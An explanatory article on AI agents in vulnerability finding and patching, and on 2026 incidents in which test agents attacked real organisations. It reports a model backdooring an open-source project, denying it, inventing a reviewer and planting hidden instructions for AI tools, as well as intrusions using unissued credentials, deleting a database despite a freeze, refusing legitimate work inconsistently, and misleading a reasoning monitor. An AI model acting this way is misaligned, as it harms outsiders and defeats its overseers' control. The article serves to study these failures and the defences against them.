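Firefox is open source, but its maker, Mozilla, employs people to maintain it. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. This suggests that having staff who control the code matters more than whether the code is public.

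The figure of 2,100 is still weak evidence about speed. Anthropic didn't say how many flaws Claude Security had found, so outsiders can't work out what share the customers repaired. The share would be 70% if it found 3,000 flaws, but only about 4% if it found 50,000. The customers also chose which code to search and may have started with projects whose engineers had time to spare, whereas volunteers can't control when a report arrives.

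A count of patches also doesn't show how many were correct, and in the experiments on patch checking, many wrong patches passed the usual tests. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Security*, describes two precautions. The agent can reach only the repository (the store of a project's code) that the customer invites it to, and it puts each patch on a separate branch, a parallel copy of the code, so the main version stays unchanged. A person has to approve the patch before it goes any further. These limits prevent the agent from changing the product directly, but the quality of the accepted patches depends on how carefully that person reads them.

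### Reports that nobody has reviewed

In October 2026, Anthropic responded to the shortage of reviewers by opening OSS Scanner, a free service that scans open-source projects for security flaws and emails the findings to their maintainers without prior review. Anthropic had already sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports to maintainers who asked for them. To enrol, a project supplies a description of itself and an isolated test environment with no internet access, according to Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA para proyectos de software* (2026).

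The agent's permissions are still narrow, so unreviewed reports don't create much risk of side effects. But maintainers now have to reproduce the findings themselves, which a specialist used to do before passing them on.

Some maintainers like the arrangement. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation calls a report with a working exploit "basically job done for an engineer", because the engineer can verify it immediately. Professional testers assessed 97 high- and critical-severity findings from an early version of the scanner and judged 85 fit to report, 11 real but already known or repeated, and one invalid.

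The experience of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, was less flattering. On 5 November the scanner sent curl's maintainers 45 supposed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives their verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| A vulnerability, of low severity | 5 |
| An ordinary bug with no security importance | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| The reverse of the truth | 1 |

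The last report described curl's correct behaviour as the flaw, and its suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability it was meant to fix. A project that applied the scanner's patches automatically would have become less safe, although nothing suggests that the model intended harm.

The two sets of results are closer than they look. Only four of the 45 curl reports were plainly mistaken, against one of the 97. The testers examined findings that the model had rated as serious, whereas it had rated 44 of the curl findings as low severity. The curl maintainers had also recently raised their standard for calling something a vulnerability. So the scanner seems to be good at finding real bugs but often wrong about which ones matter for security.

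The 41 real problems still created a lot of work. Some of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often someone had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. Within 13 days of the email, the team had dealt with 30 of them, which is very quick for an open-source project. Stenberg wrote that he might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial.

The curl team had already changed its rules to cope with the number of reports from all sources. Since 26 October, it has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public (Stenberg, 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*), so anyone can now help assess and repair them. Attackers can read these reports too, but the most dangerous flaws are still kept private. Over 90% of the reports in recent years fell below high severity, so the team gets help with most of them.

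Anthropic is also putting more pressure on maintainers by shortening its disclosure deadlines. From January 2027, its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* replaces the 90-day period with a target of publishing high- and critical-severity flaws after 30 days and others after 45, unless a patch comes sooner. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for another 14 days.

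There is a good argument for shorter disclosure periods. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the developers of OpenSSH, the remote-login software, have seen other researchers independently find flaws that AI tools had already identified. If attackers can find a flaw the same way, keeping it quiet for 90 days protects fewer people. But publishing an unrepaired flaw helps the attackers who hadn't found it, and given the backlog, there is little reason to think most maintainers could meet a 30-day deadline. The policy does commit Anthropic to agreeing on a sustainable pace before it sends large numbers of findings to one project.

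### Cloudflare's experience

Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for millions of websites, ran Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own repositories. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that its engineers first gave an ordinary coding agent a whole repository and asked it to find flaws. The agent covered very little of the code because it followed one idea at a time and its memory soon filled up.

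Their replacement is a harness that typically runs about fifty agents at once. Each looks for one kind of attack in one part of the code, and can build and run test programs in a scratch directory for that task. A second agent then tries to disprove each finding. It can't add findings of its own, so it can't turn the review into another search. For flaws in shared libraries, further agents work out whether an attacker's input could reach the flaw from outside.

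These checks reduced false alarms, but they all depend on language models, so an instruction hidden in the code could mislead the reviewing agent too.

Cloudflare's engineers also found that the model refused legitimate work inconsistently. It once refused to look for flaws in a project, then did so after a change to the environment that had nothing to do with the code. Another time, it confirmed several serious memory flaws but refused to write an exploit until someone reworded the request. Operators therefore can't rely on the model's refusals in place of permission limits.

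Patching went less well than searching. Cloudflare let the model write its own patches, and a few that went out fixed the original flaw but quietly broke something else. The post doesn't give the number or identify what broke, but it shows that harmful patches can get past the checks at a company with experienced engineers and strong reasons to be careful.

Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs by May, 400 of them high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's update. The post says Cloudflare repaired flaws where action was needed but doesn't give the number of patches, so we can't tell from it whether companies repair their own code faster.

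### What other programmes allow

These programmes grant fairly similar permissions and differ mostly in what people still have to do. The table also includes a design that Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, recommends in *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026).

| Programme | What the agent can use | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| OSS Scanner | An isolated test environment with no internet access | Maintainers check every finding and patch |
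| Claude Security | One repository, with patches on a separate branch | The customer approves each patch |
| Cloudflare's harness | The company's repositories and a scratch directory for each task | Engineers decide what to repair |
| Mandiant's design | An isolated container and a short-lived token for one repository and branch | An engineer reviews each patch and merges it |

Mandiant's token is a good example of least privilege. An agent that proposes patches needs write access to the code repository, but an ordinary engineer's credential might cover hundreds of projects. Under Czarniak's design, an attacker who took over the agent through a comment hidden in the code could alter only the branch under review, and the token would soon expire.

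The agent can only open a pull request, which is a proposed change that someone has to accept. Ordinary software then runs the usual automatic checks on the patch. If an agent reports a flaw but its attack doesn't work in the sandbox, the system discards the report before an engineer sees it. This saves a lot of time, but it loses real flaws that the agent failed to demonstrate. Czarniak warns that a working attack can still be unimportant, for instance when only an administrator could carry it out.

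Before their first Mythos scan, curl's maintainers used three other tools, including OpenAI's Codex Security. According to @IT's *curl作者がクローズドの「Mythos」による17万8000行のコード分析結果を公開* (2026), those tools led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months. Mythos then reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in 178,000 lines of code, of which the maintainers accepted one. Stenberg pointed out that the earlier tools had had easier bugs to find. People at curl verified the results and adjusted the patches from every company's model, so the project needed no special trust in any of the tools.

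Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, lets paying customers install AI-written security patches before its own engineers have finished reviewing and testing them, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). A bank with a good test system might gain several days of protection this way. A small company without one would be installing a partly checked patch on its live servers, even though no AI agent had permission to access those servers.

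### Agents that respond to attacks

Responding to an intrusion, unlike repairing source code, often leaves no time for a review. Mandiant's figures suggest that defenders will increasingly have to respond before any patch exists. Czarniak reports that attackers are exploiting flaws sooner and now start, on average, seven days before the patch is released.

Mandiant advises companies not to let a language model carry out the response. The model can sort alerts and recommend a policy, but the actions should follow fixed procedures that engineers have already written and tested.

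This applies the fixed-program approach to live systems, so a person has to take over when an attacker does something that no procedure covers. Czarniak gives no figures for how often that happens or how much damage attackers do before someone takes over. But his advice shows that a security business within one of the largest cloud providers would still keep models away from the controls.

Some useful work on live systems needs no control over them. Anthropic's May update describes a bank where Mythos Preview helped to stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after an attacker took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. Anthropic doesn't describe the model's permissions, but a model could spot such a fraud by reading records and leave an employee to hold the payment. A wrong warning would then delay one transfer. The model's rate of wrong warnings is also unknown, and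 a bank that held thousands of honest payments to catch one fraud would soon switch the model off.

### Patches that break things

Once a patch exists, people still have to install it, and there are far more patches than there used to be. Hackaday reports that Microsoft had released more than 5,100 security fixes in 2026 by mid-November. In 2025 it averaged around 100 a month. Companies can't spend weeks studying each one. Cloudflare's engineers have spoken to several security teams that aim to install a patch within two hours of a flaw's publication.

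They think the two-hour target for patches is a mistake. If a company's regression tests, which check that old features still work, take a day to run, the company can only meet the target by skipping them. In their experience, the bugs that get through as a result are often worse than the flaw the patch was meant to fix. A faster model doesn't help, because even if it writes the patch in minutes, the tests still take a day.

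A bad patch can do serious harm even without an attacker. Microsoft's monthly security update in April 2026 could make some Windows servers restart repeatedly. Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) explains that the servers at risk were domain controllers, which check people's passwords when they log in to a company's network. If all of a company's domain controllers kept restarting, its employees could be locked out of working machines. Microsoft began issuing fixes on 19 April.

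The National Security Agency's outage in November 2026, which the director of national intelligence attributed to patching, may be an example of the same problem. Other American technology systems also failed that month, but his explanation covered only the agency's outage.

An AI agent with permission to install software doesn't seem to have caused the trouble in either case. A company that wants an agent to install patches should therefore worry about haste as well as sabotage. The agent should at least have to wait for the regression tests and have no permission to turn them off.

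In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, the security expert Bruce Schneier hopes that AI could shorten the delay by testing updates in an artificial twin of a company's systems. But the twin could miss problems. One with only ordinary Windows servers would have missed the restart loop in April, because it affected domain controllers.

Cloudflare's engineers would prefer to make speed less important. They recommend defences in front of an application that keep attacks from reaching a flaw, and designs that stop a flaw in one part from exposing the others. A company with these protections has time to spend a day on tests and less reason to give an agent permission to change live servers overnight.

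### How far to trust the companies' figures

Almost all of these numbers come from companies that sell the models or services built on them, and those companies can choose which numbers to publish. For example, Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company's November confirmation rate of 94.2% includes duplicates and real bugs that the maintainers don't plan to fix. The rate is a fair measure of how often the model reports flaws that don't exist, but the share of findings that led to useful repairs is much lower.

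Anthropic publishes more than it has to. For each finding in the ledger, it posts a hash, a short code calculated from the full description. When it later publishes the description, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that nobody has changed the text. Withdrawn findings stay on the list, which is how Garrity could count them. In November Anthropic also lowered three of its totals after discovering that many reported findings were duplicates. But a hash can only confirm what the company claimed and when, so readers still have to rely on the people who examined a finding to judge whether the flaw was real and the patch any good.

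The figures are least informative about permissions. According to Claude Security's page, the agent is limited to one repository, and Cloudflare's post mentions scratch directories, but neither gives a full list of what an agent could reach while running third-party code. A careful customer would want to know which network connections were open, whose credentials the agent could use and how often it tried something the sandbox blocked. Counts of flaws and patches don't show any of this, and they could be the same whether the agents had undisclosed administrator rights or ran in a sealed container.

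## Incident reports from agents with internet access or credentials

The fullest public accounts of what agents do with wide access come from security tests that went wrong in 2026. Most of the agents had been told to break into something, and their operators had switched off the filters that normally stop a model from helping with hacking. Those tests differ greatly from defensive work such as repairing a library. But in the best-documented case, the agents had internet access partly so they could download tools, which defenders also need to do.

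### The AI Security Institute's test

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated company networks that an agent tries to break into to find a protected piece of data. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, using virtual machines to separate the agents from its other systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute allowed open internet access so that agents could fetch tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. It had also turned off the developers' filters to measure everything the models could do.

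AISI counted 19 actions, across 10 of the 122 runs, that agents took on the live internet that went beyond the test and targeted real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model for security work, took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

One Mythos 5 agent took the most serious actions and spent 34 hours on them, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). The agent searched the internet for words connected with the exercise and found an open-source project whose name happened to match one of them. It planned to get malicious code into the project and wait for an automatic update to carry the code onto a machine in the simulated network. The plan couldn't have worked, but the code could have infected anyone who later downloaded the software if the maintainer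 had accepted it.

The agent submitted its code as a proposed change that also fixed a real bug. When a member of the public warned that the change was malicious, the agent denied it and edited its earlier work to make it look harmless. It then used a second account to pose as a user who had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. It also wrote to the project's maintainers under false names and left hidden instructions for AI coding tools that might read the project's pages, although nobody had told it to deceive anyone.

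A maintainer who reviews a proposed change acts as a checker, and here the agent tried to influence the checker as well as change the code. The change would have passed a test of whether the bug was gone, but the maintainer refused it.

According to the technical report quoted in *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026), a member of the public who was suspicious of the code also helped by running it in an isolated environment, which the agent could briefly access. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being alert, with no technical barrier to stop a more capable agent.

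The sandbox was meant to protect AISI's own systems, and reassuringly, none of the agents broke out of it or tried to. It did not protect the maintainers, because the agent could reach them through a connection that AISI had left open on purpose.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, and the institute stopped every run within an hour. The behaviour had been going on since 25 July. The alert came from general security monitoring, and the test itself had no live monitoring.

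The runs were also less separate than they looked. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used the accounts, so they had credentials that no operator had given them.

### Impossible tasks and missing instructions

Some agents had tasks that seemed to have no legitimate solution. In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it could succeed only by going outside the intended exercise. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break the rules. This can't be the whole explanation, because agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed.

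AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone or to avoid manipulating people. Earlier models had not clearly needed such instructions.

Later experiments cast doubt on whether better information alone would have stopped Mythos 5. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports that AISI gave the model a summary of its work so far and let it continue. The researchers repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the model attacked just as often. It would agree that the attack was harmful, then carry on with it.

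Those edits suggest that operators shouldn't rely on a model to work out the rule from the facts. They don't show that a clear rule would have failed, because they added a fact rather than a prohibition.

The rate of attacks varied widely between models. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that in Anthropic's own replays from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, while three other models did so between 0% and 13% of the time. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they could tell they were in a test. If they could tell, good behaviour in a replay is poor evidence of how a model would behave on a real job. Newer models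 also aren't always better behaved. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

Impossible tasks are probably a problem in defensive work too. A company that asks an agent to find a serious flaw in a library doesn't know whether one exists. If the instructions treat an empty report as a failure, the agent is in much the same position as the agents in AISI's faulty runs. Operators should therefore let the agent submit an empty report, even though it proves nothing about the code.

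### Internet access now needs a reason

AISI already used detailed network controls in all its evaluations except the cyber ranges, and it is now adding them there. Anyone who wants internet access for a test must now justify it, whereas previously it was the default. AISI also committed to monitoring that can block actions during a test, and to checking that each task can be solved in the intended way.

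AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests while it made the changes it had promised. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made them and could resume most of its testing.

Willison, a software developer, was surprised that the test had no network restrictions. Given that the filters were also off, he wasn't surprised that the agents attacked real targets. AISI explained that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

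Much narrower access would have been enough to get tools. Downloading a tool means fetching a file, whereas the attack on the project required the agent to open accounts, post comments and send messages. A list of permitted sites might not have allowed the downloads while blocking the attack, since the project was on GitHub, as are many security tools. The proxy would have had to allow downloads and refuse everything else. AISI could also have installed the likely tools beforehand.

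Restrictions like these have a drawback for testers. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that some security experts think sealed tests make it harder to understand what models can really do. Defenders are less affected, because a company that wants a patch does not need to reproduce a human attacker's working conditions. It can therefore be stricter than AISI with little disadvantage.

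### Tests that were online by mistake

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July, its models bypassed the controls isolating them from the internet during security tests and broke into another company's systems. The news led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports the review's finding that Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations in six runs, which made up three incidents. The models' task was again to find hidden data on a simulated network, and the prompts set no limits on where to look. Anthropic had not meant to grant internet access, and the prompts said there was none, but a mistake in setting up the tests left the connection open. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the tests.

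| Model | What it did | What it did when the target looked real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Broke into a company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software store | Decided that it was in a simulation after all |
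| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped |

In the Mythos 5 case, one connection let the agent reach 15 real systems, which installed and ran the package while it was online for about an hour. One system belonged to a security company that routinely scans new packages. Although the agent had no prior information that the company existed, it used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. The software store's security systems removed the package, which probably prevented more installations.

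Nobody noticed the three incidents when they happened. The earliest dates from April, and Anthropic found it in July. The first two affected organisations it reached had not detected the intrusions either. Operators can only undo a side effect they know about, so a backup or a rollback plan would have been little use during those three months.

In September, Anthropic (2026) added a fourth incident, from January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after it tried to abandon its task and couldn't. The first review had missed the records of this incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security, and found no other case as serious.

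Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. By September it thought it had put too much weight on what Claude said it believed. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the record with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but behaved much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now faults the models for interpreting evidence in whatever way lets them continue the task and for being willing to cause harm to finish it.

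The model that stopped kept attacking in most of Anthropic's replays of that run, so its original decision may have been lucky and is weaker evidence of good judgement than it first appeared. Opus 4.7 went ahead significantly less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. This is some reason to state an agent's limits plainly, even though nobody can rely on the agent to follow them.

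Anthropic found that a monitor that reviewed the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated. A rule that blocks all outgoing connections applies regardless of how the model describes its environment.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out new practices for its own security tests and for outside firms that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. By default, the sandbox has no internet access. Its only outside connection is to the model, and the keys are kept outside the sandbox. Someone must verify this setup before every evaluation. Testers should also confirm that each task has a solution and have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox under close supervision.

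The prompt has to include an instruction that states what is off limits. If someone has left a connection open, "You should not access the internet" still applies, but "You do not have internet access" is false. In the four incidents, the false statement gave the models a reason to treat real systems as part of a simulation.

Anthropic has also built a classifier that watches for attempts to probe or escape a test environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This provides the monitoring that Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, sees as missing in all these cases. "You just don't test without monitoring," he told Scientific American in *AI agents went rogue again*.

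How much harm monitoring can prevent depends on its speed. Insurance Journal reports that OpenAI wants its safety teams to hear of worrying behaviour within 30 minutes. The malicious package was online for an hour, so an alert that quick might have protected some of the 15 systems. It would be too slow to save a database, which an agent can delete in seconds. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned after the incidents that detection after the fact would not be enough.

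### A deleted database and a government website

Agents have also done damage during ordinary work. Digitalis describes a widely cited case at Replit, whose software lets people build applications with an AI agent. The agent deleted a production database despite a "code and action freeze", an explicit instruction to make no more changes without permission. It could do this because it still had the access it used for normal development.

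The freeze was a request to the model, and nothing in the surrounding system enforced it. If the operators had removed the agent's write access during the freeze, it could not have destroyed the database. Reviewing the agent's code afterwards could not have restored the data. As with the outages from hurried patching, the loss can be explained without assuming that the agent meant harm.

In a second case, in June 2026, an OpenAI agent got information without authorisation from an Australian government data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Britain's AI minister recalled the incident in a speech covered in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* (2026) reports the minister's warning that AI agents are likely to breach Britain's defences too. The TechRadar article lists the Australian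 case alongside ones in which models left their test environments, so the breach may not be an example of ordinary use.

An organisation that hasn't noticed a breach can't change stolen passwords or warn customers until somebody tells it. TechRadar reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. Britain is considering rules on reporting such incidents. But in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, says the plans contain no timetable and no obligation on AI developers.

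### How far the cases apply to defensive work

These numbers don't show how often incidents would occur in defensive work. At AISI, nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs and one of Sol's 35 included an unsanctioned action, but most of the actions were part of one agent's campaign. The Hacker News also points out that AISI's report doesn't establish that the two models were tested under matching conditions. Anthropic's first review found six bad runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. That figure can't be used as a rate either, because an agent in a properly sealed test could not have attacked an outsider even if it was inclined to.

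The cases also aren't independent, because several companies' announcements partly reflect one mistake. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* notes that Irregular traced its customers' public disclosures to the same underlying issue. Another evaluator, METR (2026), found no evidence of agents hacking third parties in a first scan of its tests.

Experts disagree about how much to blame the models. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American. She worries more about the people who equip agents to do harm. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, stresses that agents from several developers chose unauthorised routes even though the companies have enormous financial reasons to prevent this. Mitchell's point explains why the agents were attacking something, but not why one of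 them invented a reviewer to deceive a stranger. Defenders should worry about that deception, because an agent that submits a patch also has to convince a reviewer to accept it.

Defensive agents should be safer in some respects because they usually aren't told to break into a network, and many will run on models with their filters in place. Anthropic found that the filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it first reported. But those filters also stop the model from writing exploits, which defenders sometimes need. Security partners who use Mythos 5 therefore get it without the filters, as Anthropic confirms, and have to rely on their own limits and monitoring.

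The cases are much better evidence of what a check of the final answer can miss. The answer in these exercises was a short piece of hidden data, which a program could have marked right or wrong instantly. A correct answer would have passed even if the agent had broken into a real company to look for it. By the time anyone could have checked Mythos 5's answer in Anthropic's test, the 15 systems had already run its package.
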